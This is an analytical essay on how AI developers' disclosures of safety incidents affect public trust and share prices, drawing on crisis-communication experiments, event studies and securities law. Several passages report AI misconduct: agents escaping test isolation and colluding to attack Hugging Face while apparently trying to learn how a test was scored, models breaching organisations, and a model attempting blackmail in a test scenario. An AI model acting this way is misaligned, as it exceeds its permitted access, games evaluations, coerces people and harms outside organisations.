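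In another of her experiments, 274 Belgians read about a company that had ignored warnings and let drinking water become polluted. Some read that the same thing could happen in Belgium. They rated the company at 3.8 out of 7 if it apologised and 3.0 if it denied responsibility. Others read that the pollution was in India and couldn't happen in Belgium, and the company's response made no significant difference to their ratings. Among people who thought they might be at risk, a plain apology also earned a much higher rating than an emotional one (4.6 compared with 2.9). If this carries over to AI, a business that fears an attack by AI agents will care more than most readers about whether the developer accepts responsibility, and it will want a factual statement rather than an emotional one.

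*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) combines six of the researchers' own experiments, with 1,573 students in Canada and Spain. The students read about either a politician who had accepted a prohibited donation or a doctor who had neglected a patient. They trusted him more if he confessed than if someone else exposed him, but the correlation was only 0.13, so who revealed the wrongdoing explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in trust. This estimate is probably more realistic than the large difference in the Belgian experiment, because the researchers included experiments they would otherwise have left unpublished.

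They also tested whether explaining a confession helps. In the main experiment, the politician scored 3.76 out of 9 for trustworthiness if a third party exposed him, 4.75 if he simply confessed, 5.63 if he also said why he was confessing, and 5.73 if he described how he had discovered the problem. Across all six experiments, such explanations helped less. The paper gives the same correlation, 0.13, but the test statistic is only about half as large, so the effect was probably about half as large too. Explanations also didn't make him seem more expert. An AI company that describes how it discovered a break-in by its own agents may therefore seem more honest, but no more competent.

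Researchers have several theories about why speaking first works. The news may seem less valuable once the person it concerns has shared it, or that person may describe the events in milder terms. In *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (2003), mock jurors reinterpreted the evidence as less damaging when they heard it from the defendant's side. If readers do the same with AI incidents, early disclosure could lead them to underestimate a serious fault.

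### When speaking first doesn't help

The benefit of admitting a failure depends on the company's reputation. *Softening the blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) found in three experiments that when a company with a poor reputation revealed its own bad news, people trusted it more and were more willing to choose it than if someone else did. For well-regarded companies, it made no difference who broke the news.

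*Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018), an experiment with 273 Dutch participants, found that among companies that spoke first, those with good reputations ended up more trusted than those with bad ones. This is consistent with Fennis and Stroebe's results, because a well-regarded company can remain more trusted than a distrusted one after both confess, even if it gains nothing by confessing before someone exposes it. Since most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, Fennis and Stroebe's results suggest that these companies have something to gain from speaking first.

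The Dutch experiment compared crises involving a harmful product with moral ones, and also found that speaking first worked better than waiting when the crisis involved a harmful product. A break-in by AI agents could count as either kind. People who think the company built a faulty product may respond well to an early report, but the report may do little to answer the moral complaint of those who think it was reckless to run the test at all.

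Speaking first also stops working when people recognise it as a tactic. The mock jurors gave the defendant no credit once the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic, but repeating the damaging evidence without mentioning the tactic did not remove the benefit. *Weathering the crisis* (Lee, 2016) found that organisations also lost the benefit when people knew the message was meant to persuade them. Critics usually explain what AI companies stand to gain from a disclosure, so the experiments may overstate how much these companies benefit from speaking first.

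Not every study finds that the source of bad news matters. In Lewin and Warren's *Calls to Action*, people punished companies no matter who reported the bad news, perhaps because a steady failure to meet social goals is harder to reinterpret than a single event.

There is little evidence about very serious failures. *Exploring the effects of accepting responsibility and stealing thunder* (2023) notes that apologies and similar responses have been ineffective in extreme crises, and proposes that early disclosure might work better. That is a hypothesis, so an AI company whose agents had shut down a hospital would be unwise to rely on it.

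Participants in the experiments by Claeys and by Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues read about only one failure, so the findings may not hold for repeated failures. People learn from a first confession that a company is candid and that it made a mistake. By the fourth, they already know it is candid and mainly learn that it keeps making mistakes. The company's actions between confessions should therefore matter more as the confessions accumulate. A Korean study, *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication* (2021), examines follow-up action and transparent communication as ways to get more benefit from speaking first. The effect may also vary between countries, according to *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* (2017), which compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western cultures.

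### Why silence can still pay

Speaking first is better than exposure, but a company may hope that nobody will ever find out. Kotowski (2004), in *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, reviewed earlier studies of courtrooms and politics and found a consistent ranking. People were most persuasive when no bad news came out, less so when they revealed it themselves, and least when somebody else did. (An unpublished study of dating was an exception. Seventy per cent of people agreed to a date with someone who admitted to having a curable sexually transmitted disease, compared with 60 per cent when the subject didn't come up.)

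A company that cares only about its reputation will therefore stay silent if the chance of exposure is below a certain level:

threshold = (N − S) / (N − E)

N is the company's rating if no bad news comes out, S is its rating if it confesses, and E is its rating if someone exposes it. For the Belgian company that gave only the facts, S was 3.29 and E was 2.58. If N were 5, an invented figure, the threshold would be (5 − 3.29) / (5 − 2.58), or about 71 per cent. The company would do better to say nothing unless it thought the chance of exposure was higher than that.

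The prosecutor in the experiment exposed a fraud but not a separate attempt to hide it. If people also learned of a cover-up and gave the company the lowest rating, 1, the threshold would fall to about 43 per cent.

Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite research in which people gave more credit for a confession when the wrongdoer was unlikely to have been caught. So companies get the most credit for admitting failures they could probably have hidden. They also have the least selfish reason to admit those failures, so it would be risky for the public to rely on reputation alone to reveal AI failures.

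### What happened when Cruise left out the worst part

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise told journalists about the collision but not the dragging.

A law firm hired by Cruise later found that the company had tried to show regulators a full video and let it "speak for itself". Connection problems probably interrupted the video in some meetings, and Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging aloud.

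California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Within days Cruise stopped its driverless operations nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. It also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December, having spent more than $10 billion on it.

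The fines were tiny compared with the loss of the business, but the concealment didn't cause all of that loss. General Motors blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition, and California might have suspended the permits over the dragging even if Cruise had disclosed it. Still, a full account might have earned Cruise some sympathy, because another driver had hit the pedestrian first. Leaving out the dragging gave regulators a reason to doubt everything else Cruise told them.

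A company may give an incomplete account of a failure without meaning to deceive anyone. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues note that crisis managers often avoid giving details early because the facts may change. This seems to have happened with the Hugging Face incident. Dan Shipper, who heads the company Every, told Axios that researchers were worried because the problem behind it was apparently "more long-term and widespread than they initially thought". A company that waits for every fact may let somebody else break the news, but one that speaks too confidently on the first day may later seem to have hidden something. Companies can reduce both risks by saying early what they know and what they are still investigating.

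### Who spoke first in 2026?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, with the earliest incident in April. The table compares these cases with Cruise.

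| Incident | When it happened | Who spoke first | Outside findings and reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's taxi dragged a pedestrian | 2 October 2023 | Cruise, without mentioning the dragging | California suspended its permits after 22 days |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, three days after the attack ended | METR and Redwood Research published reports on 26 August, and a US senator opened an inquiry in September |
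| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on 30 July | Critics attacked its later explanation to Congress |

Hugging Face, the victim, had already revealed the attack, but OpenAI could still be the first to reveal who was responsible. The experiments don't include such a mixed case. The research on unlikely exposure suggests that OpenAI would get less credit than if nobody had known about the attack, because Hugging Face was already looking for the culprit.

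Anthropic is more like the companies that confessed in the experiments, but more than three months passed between the earliest incident and the disclosure. The damage from that delay depends on when the company found out. A company that reports an old break-in within a week of discovering it was slow to notice but prompt in telling people, while one that knew for three months hid it for that long. A useful disclosure therefore gives the dates of both the incident and its discovery.

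The politician in the student experiments gained trust by explaining how he had found the problem. But Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues caution that explanations help only if they reflect well on the person giving them, and one that the speaker has to retract does not. Anthropic caused further trouble by blaming misconfiguration in a letter to Congress, an explanation it later walked back. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident.

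The outside reports made it harder to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as a minor accident. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The numbers are strong evidence of the scale of the failure, but the conclusion about motive is more open to dispute because it depends on how METR interpreted the agents' behaviour and reasoning.

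Meta also reported that models had escaped their restrictions during internal testing, according to Axios. In its own tests, the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, so neither company controlled how the public first heard of these actions.

These cases can't show whether speaking first protected anyone's reputation. OpenAI's agents worked together to attack a well-known company, while Anthropic's incidents were spread over several months. The companies also started with different reputations. Anthropic spoke when the Hugging Face attack was already news, which may have made its own incidents seem less unusual, or may have made people more alarmed that the problem was spreading. No pollster measured trust in each company just before and after its disclosure.

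### Admitting a weakness in a system card

A system card usually mixes good results with bad ones. Researchers call such a message two-sided, and have long known candour can make a speaker more persuasive. Kotowski describes a 1978 experiment in which people found a speaker more honest and more persuasive when he argued against what they thought was his own interest. He also describes a waiter who warned customers that the dish they had chosen wasn't good that evening and recommended a slightly cheaper one. The customers trusted him, ordered more and tipped him better.

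In advertising, messages that admit a flaw tend to be more credible than messages that contain only praise, but they don't reliably sell more. A customer may believe an advertisement that admits a phone has a poor camera, and buy a different phone because of the camera. Outside advertising, messages that raise an objection and rebut it are more credible and persuasive than messages that mention no objections. If the objection is left unanswered, the message is less persuasive than one that mentions none, and no more credible.

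This suggests that an AI company should publish a bad result together with what it has done about it. But companies can't always do that honestly. When Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have behaved better because it recognised some tests, it had no simple fix to announce. Claiming to have one might have made the system card more persuasive but less accurate.

Advertisers also usually admit only minor weaknesses. A car maker may concede that its car comes in few colours, but not that the brakes sometimes fail. A company whose system card reports deception or dangerous abilities in its model is admitting a weakness in what readers want to know about, so the results from advertising probably understate the risk to the company.

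### Do headlines punish the companies that test most?

In May 2025, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model had attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs of one fictional scenario. News reports presented this as something alarming about Claude. A month later, Anthropic published results for 16 models from several developers. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. The first headlines were about Claude because Anthropic had looked for the problem and published the result.

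OpenAI had a similar experience in April 2025. Its system card for o3 reported that the model gave false answers to 33 per cent of questions in a test about people, compared with 16 per cent for the older o1. The increase quickly became a news story.

A company that runs more tests will get more alarming results even if its models are no worse. Suppose any test of any model has a 5 per cent chance of an alarming result, and the tests are independent. A company that runs 10 tests has a 40 per cent chance of at least one alarming result (1 − 0.95¹⁰), while a company that runs 100 is almost certain to get one. If both publish all their results, a reader who only counts bad headlines will blame the more careful company.

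Outside testing doesn't remove this problem by itself. Most of the 19 actions the UK AI Security Institute documented came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and only two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts would show that Mythos 5 behaves worse only if the institute had given both models similar tasks a similar number of times.

But silence can bring bad headlines too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, a document much like a system card, until weeks later. Journalists and AI policy experts criticised the delay, and 60 British politicians signed an open letter that August accusing the company of breaking a commitment to be open about its safety testing. Anthropic's sales grew quickly after the blackmail story, so bad publicity doesn't always do lasting commercial harm.

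These examples show that candid companies sometimes get worse coverage than their rivals for faults they share, but not how often this happens. To find out, a researcher would have to count the unfavourable stories about each company and compare them with the number of tests it had published, allowing for the extra coverage that famous companies attract whatever they do. Nobody seems to have done this. Giving every developer's models the same tests and publishing the results together, as Anthropic did with the 16 models, would also help, because journalists could then see whether a fault was limited to one company.

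## How do investors respond to safety announcements?

Investors react to a safety announcement by estimating its effect on profits, which is a separate question from whether the company is honest. On 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei called for a slower pace, chipmakers' shares fell sharply. On 30 November, when Anthropic delayed training its next model, its shares rose 16 per cent. Other news arrived on both days, so neither move can be attributed to the announcement alone. Economists have averaged the reactions to hundreds of announcements about social responsibility and companies' use of AI, but applying those results to AI safety requires extrapolation.

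### How an event study works

To estimate a share's abnormal return, the part of its movement that the market doesn't explain, researchers first fix the day when investors could react. Amodei's essay appeared on a Saturday, so its event day is the following Monday. They then take a period before the event, often 100 trading days or more, and fit a straight line to the share's daily returns plotted against the market's. The slope of the line is beta, and its height when the market return is zero is alpha. Finally, they compute an abnormal return for each day in the event window, the few days around the announcement, and add these up:

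cumulative abnormal return = Σ [actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)]

Suppose a share with an alpha of 0 and a beta of 1.5 falls 3.0 per cent on a day when the market falls 1.2 per cent. Its abnormal return is −3.0 − (1.5 × −1.2) = −1.2 per cent. If the abnormal returns on the next two days are −0.5 and +0.4 per cent, the total for the three-day window is −1.3 per cent. A longer window picks up leaks and slow reactions, but also more unrelated news.

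The calculation understates the effect when the same news moves the whole market. Suppose the announcement caused 1.0 percentage point of the market's 1.2 per cent fall. Without it, the market would have fallen 0.2 per cent and the share about 0.3 per cent, so the true effect on the share was −2.7 per cent. The standard method gives less than half of that, because it subtracts the market's reaction to the announcement along with its unrelated movements. The problem is serious for AI news because large AI companies make up much of the US market. Researchers can reduce it by comparing AI shares with an index that excludes them.

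The other difficulty is that an abnormal return may be due to chance. If a share typically moves 2 per cent a day for reasons unrelated to the market, an abnormal return of −1.2 per cent after a single announcement is not unusual. Averaged over 100 separate announcements, the typical error shrinks to about 0.2 per cent, and an average of −1.2 per cent would be very hard to attribute to chance. But the announcements need to fall on different days, because thirty chipmakers whose shares drop on the same Monday are closer to one observation than to thirty.

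### Do investors reward good conduct?

Event studies of corporate social responsibility find that investors punish bad news, but differ on whether they reward good news. *Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth* (Krüger, 2015) found a strongly negative reaction to bad news about a company's conduct and a weakly negative one to good news. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction* (Flammer, 2013), which looked only at environmental news, found that share prices rose after reports that a company had helped the environment and fell after reports that it had harmed it. Over the decades studied, the penalty for harm grew and the reward for helping shrank.

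The exceptions in Krüger's results are more useful for AI than his averages. Investors welcomed good news from companies with a history of treating people badly, where it might make up for past behavior. They disliked good news when managers seemed to be spending shareholders' money for their own satisfaction. By that reasoning, investors should respond better to a company that stops training to fix its security after a break-in than to one that makes a large donation to safety research when it has no problem to solve.

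A record of good conduct may also reduce how far a company's shares fall after bad news. In *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009) studied 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies. Shares lost less value if the company had a record of activities that benefited society at large, but a record of treating trading partners well gave no such protection.

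This seems to contradict Lewin and Warren, who found that news of bad conduct raised perceived hypocrisy more for Clorox than for Monsanto. But they asked ordinary people how hypocritical a company was, and investors may think a company hypocritical and still expect a lawsuit to cost it little. If both findings carry over to AI, a safety record could protect Anthropic's share price in a scandal that badly damages its public reputation.

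### Studies of AI announcements

Most event studies of AI look at companies that adopt the technology or invest in it. The largest of three recent ones, *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck, 2026), examined 526 AI announcements made between 2015 and 2024 by members of the STOXX Europe 600, an index of large and medium-sized European companies. The average return was −0.176 per cent over three days. For a company worth €50 billion, that is an €88 million loss of market value, perhaps more than the AI project cost.

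The reaction was less negative when the company named a specific AI technology, worked with AI specialists or made the announcement after the release of ChatGPT. Mentioning European rules such as the AI Act made no significant difference. The result for specific announcements resembles what Ganz and Grimes found with shoppers, but companies chose how much detail to give. Those with a working system can describe it more exactly than those with only a plan, so investors may have been responding to the better project.

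British results are closer to zero. Kurter and Bhatti (2025), in *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, studied 138 announcements by 53 FTSE 100 companies and found an average gain of 0.114 per cent on the day, which could easily be due to chance. Early adopters and companies with high credit ratings lost value. Averages can also combine opposite reactions. Laviola, Renzi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence investment announcements and stock prices*, found gains when the investment had an economic purpose and concerned people inside the company, but both positive and negative reactions when it had a social purpose and concerned outsiders.

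Studies of AI adoption announcements tell us little about safety announcements, because investors have different things to judge. If a supermarket buys a chatbot, they ask whether it will save more than it costs. If OpenAI stops training a model, they have to judge how long its next product will be delayed, whether rivals will gain, and whether the company has avoided a disaster. The adoption studies are mainly useful for showing how large an effect to expect. An average reaction of a fifth of a percentage point is too small to detect on any single day, so finding an effect of that size from system cards or new safety policies would take hundreds of cases, and there are only a few frontier companies.

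### The sell-off of 14 September 2026

News reports from 14 September use prices from different hours, so the size of the fall varies by source. The daily changes for companies in the table come from the Los Angeles Times, which doesn't label them as closing figures. The closing figures for the indices and the Nasdaq's low come from RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026). The other figures from during the day come from two versions of a Reuters story: The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* (2026) and Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026).

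| Share or index | Change on the day | Largest fall reported during trading |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, part-owner of OpenAI | −11% | −13.2% |
| Nvidia | −3%, to $210.96 | −3.6% |
| AMD | −4% | −5.6% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (chipmakers) | −5.9% | −6% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.6% | −1.3% |

The Nasdaq recovered more than half of its early loss, while chipmakers recovered almost none of theirs. With an alpha of 0 and a beta of 1.5 against the Nasdaq, assumed for illustration, the chip index had an abnormal return of about −5.1 per cent and Nvidia had one of about −2.2 per cent. SoftBank trades in Tokyo, where the Nikkei lost 0.8 per cent, so its abnormal return was about −9.8 per cent.

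Other news could also have pushed prices down. Saudi Arabia had closed an important oil pipeline after a drone attack, and traders saw a nearly 90 per cent chance that the US central bank would raise interest rates that week. The yield on 10-year US government bonds briefly reached 5 per cent for the first time since 2023, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/14/2026* (2026). Higher yields reduce the present value of profits expected years from now, which especially hurts technology shares. Reporters disagreed about the main cause. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) blamed the AI executives for the market's fall, while RTTNews thought the market largely followed the price of oil.

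Software companies also depend on distant profits, so rising yields should have hurt them too, yet the Dow Jones software index gained 3.3 per cent. Ten-year yields also ended the day slightly lower. Oil and interest rates may explain much of the wider market's movement, but they don't explain well why chipmakers did so much worse than software makers. Fear of an AI slowdown explains the gap better. If the companies training AI models slow down, they may need fewer chips, and software firms get more time before AI competes with their products. The effect on software firms is a guess, though, and the software index may have risen for unrelated reasons.

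The effect of OpenAI's delayed share listing is harder to separate, particularly for SoftBank. Altman said that weekend that the company wouldn't list in 2026. Investors already had reason to expect this. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief had told staff so in August. Altman only ruled out an earlier date, so the delay probably accounts for less of SoftBank's fall than the headlines suggested. Because he cited safety as the reason for the delay, subtracting its effect would also remove part of the response to a safety announcement.

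The analysts The Straits Times quoted focused on the finances rather than the dangers of AI. Ipek Ozkardeskaya of Swissquote asked who would pay for data centres if demand grew more slowly, since the debts and leases would remain. Charu Chanana of Saxo Bank pointed out that chip valuations assumed both strong demand and relentless progress, so even a possible delay could lead investors to take profits. Deutsche Bank doubted that companies would hold back while rivals continued.

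Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, called the warnings "hype and puffery" and a cover for slowing growth. Someone who agreed with him would have had good reason to sell chip shares that morning, and so would someone who believed Amodei. The sell-off is therefore evidence that investors expected less growth, but it gives almost no indication of how many believed the warning.

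### Did the fall last?

SoftBank's fall was large, but its shares had also lost about 10 per cent in April after news that OpenAI had missed growth targets. Investors therefore reacted to the slowdown call and the delayed listing about as strongly as they had to ordinary bad news about OpenAI's sales. According to the German article *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), Nvidia's shares fell nearly 5 per cent in overnight trading after the Wall Street Journal reported on 3 December that OpenAI's revenue was almost 20 per cent below its target for the quarter. That drop was bigger than Nvidia's on 14 September, although overnight prices rest on few trades.

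The Nasdaq recovered within a week. It closed at a record 27,122 on 21 September, about 3 per cent above its level before the sell-off, with chipmakers leading the gains. STL.News' *Stock Market Today* (2026) credited lower oil prices, lower bond yields and renewed enthusiasm for AI. The recovery doesn't prove that investors ignored Amodei, because prices may still have ended up lower than they would have been without his call, and a broad rally can hide that effect.

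Investors' reaction to OpenAI's actual pauses is harder to see in share prices than their reaction to talk of a slowdown. Chip shares may have dipped after the company disclosed its two-week training pause on 18 August, but the chip index stayed above its 14 September close, which was its lowest in well over a month. On 28 September, when reports appeared that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the Nasdaq fell 0.9 per cent and the broader S&P 500 fell 0.8 per cent. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/28/2026* (2026) attributed this to bond yields. Nvidia rose that day, but it had just announced a huge purchase of its own shares, which could have offset a fall caused by the reports.

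A two-week pause at one company barely changes the demand for chips, but a slowdown across the industry could change it a great deal. So it would make sense for investors to react more to an essay that raised the prospect of an industry-wide slowdown, even if it committed nobody to one, than to a single company's pause. The pause is still better evidence of honesty, because the company gave something up.

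### Lower risk, slower growth or more demand for security?

A safety announcement can change an investor's forecast in several ways at once. The investor may think a disaster, a lawsuit or a harsh new law is less likely, or expect products to arrive later. If the announcement describes how well AI can attack computers, the investor may also expect businesses to spend more on defence. The table shows roughly what pattern of price changes each expectation would produce.

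| What investors expect | The company making the announcement | Chipmakers | Security companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer disasters and harsh laws | Up | Up, if one accident could bring rules for everyone | Little change |
| Slower AI progress | Down, especially if rivals carry on | Down | Little change |
| More attacks using AI | Up if it sells defences, down if people blame it | Little change | Up |

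Share prices can move a good deal even when investors aren't sure that growth will slow. If all of a company's future profits arrive a year late and investors discount them at 10 per cent a year, the company loses about 9 per cent of its value (1 − 1/1.1). If investors give that delay a 30 per cent chance, the shares should fall by 2.7 per cent, close to Nvidia's fall on 14 September.

A short delay costs much less. By the same formula, pushing all profits back by six weeks lowers a company's value by 1.1 per cent. If the pause also cut the probability of a disaster that wipes out the company from 5 to 3 per cent, it would add about 2 per cent to the company's value, more than offsetting the loss. The calculation leaves out the customers a company might permanently lose to a faster rival, which AI executives usually worry about.

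### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so investors could for the first time respond to a frontier AI company's safety decision by trading its own shares. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, and that the company was moving more than 100 further employees out of the teams that build its models.

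The company's shares opened about 7 per cent higher and closed up 15.9 per cent, while the Nasdaq gained 1.4 per cent, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). At first sight, investors seem to have rewarded the company for slowing down.

Purchases by index funds may also explain the price move. MSCI, which compiles share indices, was adding Anthropic to its global index after the close that day, so funds that copy the index had to buy the shares. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Record IPO Pop Has Vanished* had mentioned the coming purchases six days earlier, along with an estimate that such funds could buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Investors should in theory have already allowed for these purchases, but heavy buying can still lift the price of a newly listed company because relatively few of its shares are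 available to trade. The German article *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) suggested that investors might expect a cautious company to fare better with regulators, but said that nobody outside could tell what had caused the price move.

Security news may also have moved share prices. Rumours spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, and on the Monday it published four papers on theoretical attacks against two widely used algorithms. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, rose 10.1 per cent that day and its competitor CrowdStrike rose 8.3 per cent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). On 3 December, after Anthropic and seven other technology companies urged organisations to adopt stronger encryption quickly, shares in both security companies were up about 13 per cent during trading, CoinGape's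 *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High* reported. Anthropic closed 8.3 per cent higher. Investors seem to have treated warnings about AI and encryption as good news for companies that sell protection, including Anthropic.

An event study can't settle the question yet. By 30 November there were only five full daily returns from which to estimate Anthropic's alpha and beta. As a rough guess, a beta of 2 gives an abnormal return of about 13 per cent, and a beta of 3 gives about 11.5. A bigger problem is that the share price moves sharply even without safety news. It was down 10.9 per cent on the morning of 20 November, when NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Sinks 10% On First Full-Day Of Trading Post Nasdaq Debut* cited worries about AI spending and interest rates, and down 11.1 per cent on the morning of 24 November. If its usual daily movement is about 8 per cent, an abnormal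 gain of 13 per cent is only 1.6 times as large, which isn't enough to rule out chance.

Index funds mostly trade near the close to match the index price, so they are less likely to have caused the 7 per cent jump at the opening than the further 8 per cent gain during the day. However, traders could have bought early to sell to the funds later. The safest reading is that a six-week delay didn't frighten Anthropic's investors, but it is too early to say that they liked it.

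Public shareholders couldn't have stopped the delay. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes through a special share, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors can still put pressure on the company by selling their shares, because a low share price would make any further fundraising more expensive. At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments but had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing.

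### Private investors and what OpenAI's price can't tell us

OpenAI still has no publicly traded shares, so its value is visible only when it raises money or existing shareholders sell privately. A funding round in March 2026 valued it at $852 billion, and Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May (Eadicicco and Duffy, *OpenAI files for IPO*, 2026). By November, OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). Between March and November, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company paused training twice and shelved a model.

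Investors may still have cared about the incidents. A valuation that a company seeks is not yet a price anyone has paid. Sales also grew over the same months, and OpenAI might have asked for more without the incidents. Private investors often receive special rights, such as getting their money back before other shareholders, so the headline valuation is higher than an ordinary share would justify. Some investors are also suppliers, and a chipmaker may accept a high share price to keep a customer. AMD, Nvidia, Microsoft and others bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares privately at the time of its listing.

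Private share prices are also too infrequent for an event study. *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* (The Paypers, June 2026) reported that Anthropic's valuation on private trading platforms had risen 123 per cent since the start of the year, compared with about 11 per cent for OpenAI. During that period Anthropic refused the Defense Department's demands, which might have impressed some investors, and dropped its promise to pause, which might have pleased others. It was also selling far more software. Because the prices are weeks apart, nobody can tell which of these developments moved them.

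In early October, before Anthropic's listing, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. Amodei had called for a slowdown in an essay three weeks earlier. The buyers lowered their estimates to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and lowered them again after technology shares fell 6.4 per cent on 5 November. The company's finances and the fall in technology shares are enough to explain these changes, and there is no sign that Amodei's essay lowered the estimates.

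Criticism of Anthropic's safety record did not keep buyers away from its IPO either. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its planned range, and they closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

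A part-owner's share price isn't a good substitute for OpenAI's either. If OpenAI made up 40 per cent of SoftBank's value and nothing else had changed, SoftBank's 11 per cent fall would mean that OpenAI had lost about 27 per cent of its value. If OpenAI made up 60 per cent, it would have lost about 18 per cent. SoftBank also borrows to invest, which magnifies its losses, and has other holdings that AI news affects. The share prices of larger owners are even less informative. Amazon had a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, but for an owner worth $2.5 trillion, a 10 per cent change in such a stake would change the owner's value by only about 0.4 per cent, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily price movements.

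### When a safety claim misleads shareholders

A safety announcement is legally riskier for a company that sells shares, because investors who lose money may sue over it. Under US rules against securities fraud, mainly Rule 10b-5, they generally have to show that the company made a misleading statement about something important to investors, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Lawyers often use an event study to show the loss. If a company's shares have an abnormal return of −8 per cent on the day it admits that it exaggerated a test, that is evidence of how much the exaggeration had raised the share price. The rule also covers private sales, so being unlisted doesn't exempt OpenAI.

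The law is stricter about the documents for a public offering. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company can be liable for an important false statement in them even if it didn't mean to deceive. Anthropic's prospectus warns that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight. Such warnings usually protect a company, but not if they present something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a US appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent, because it had kept describing security failures as a risk without mentioning a flaw it had found in its social network Google+. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. An AI company would risk the same complaint if it wrote that its agents "could" escape a test when it knew they already had.

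The clearest precedent for penalizing a company over a safety claim is the US securities regulator's case against Boeing. After a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The regulator said Boeing already knew that a flight-control system posed a continuing safety problem. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The regulator has also fined companies for exaggerating their use of AI, but those cases were about the technology's capabilities, not its safety.

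Courts often dismiss complaints about general optimism, which they call puffery, reasoning that no sensible investor relies on it. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and wouldn't bend to business or political pressure, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A shareholder would struggle to prove that statement false, but investigators could check the statement that pretraining would start at least six weeks late against the company's computer records. Shareholder lawsuits therefore give companies a reason to avoid the specific claims that are most useful to the public. However, a company that has published detailed results also has better evidence that it hid nothing.

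Advocacy groups have already brought a different kind of lawsuit against Anthropic. According to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, it alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. The groups' complaint is about danger to the public, so it doesn't depend on a fall in the share price.

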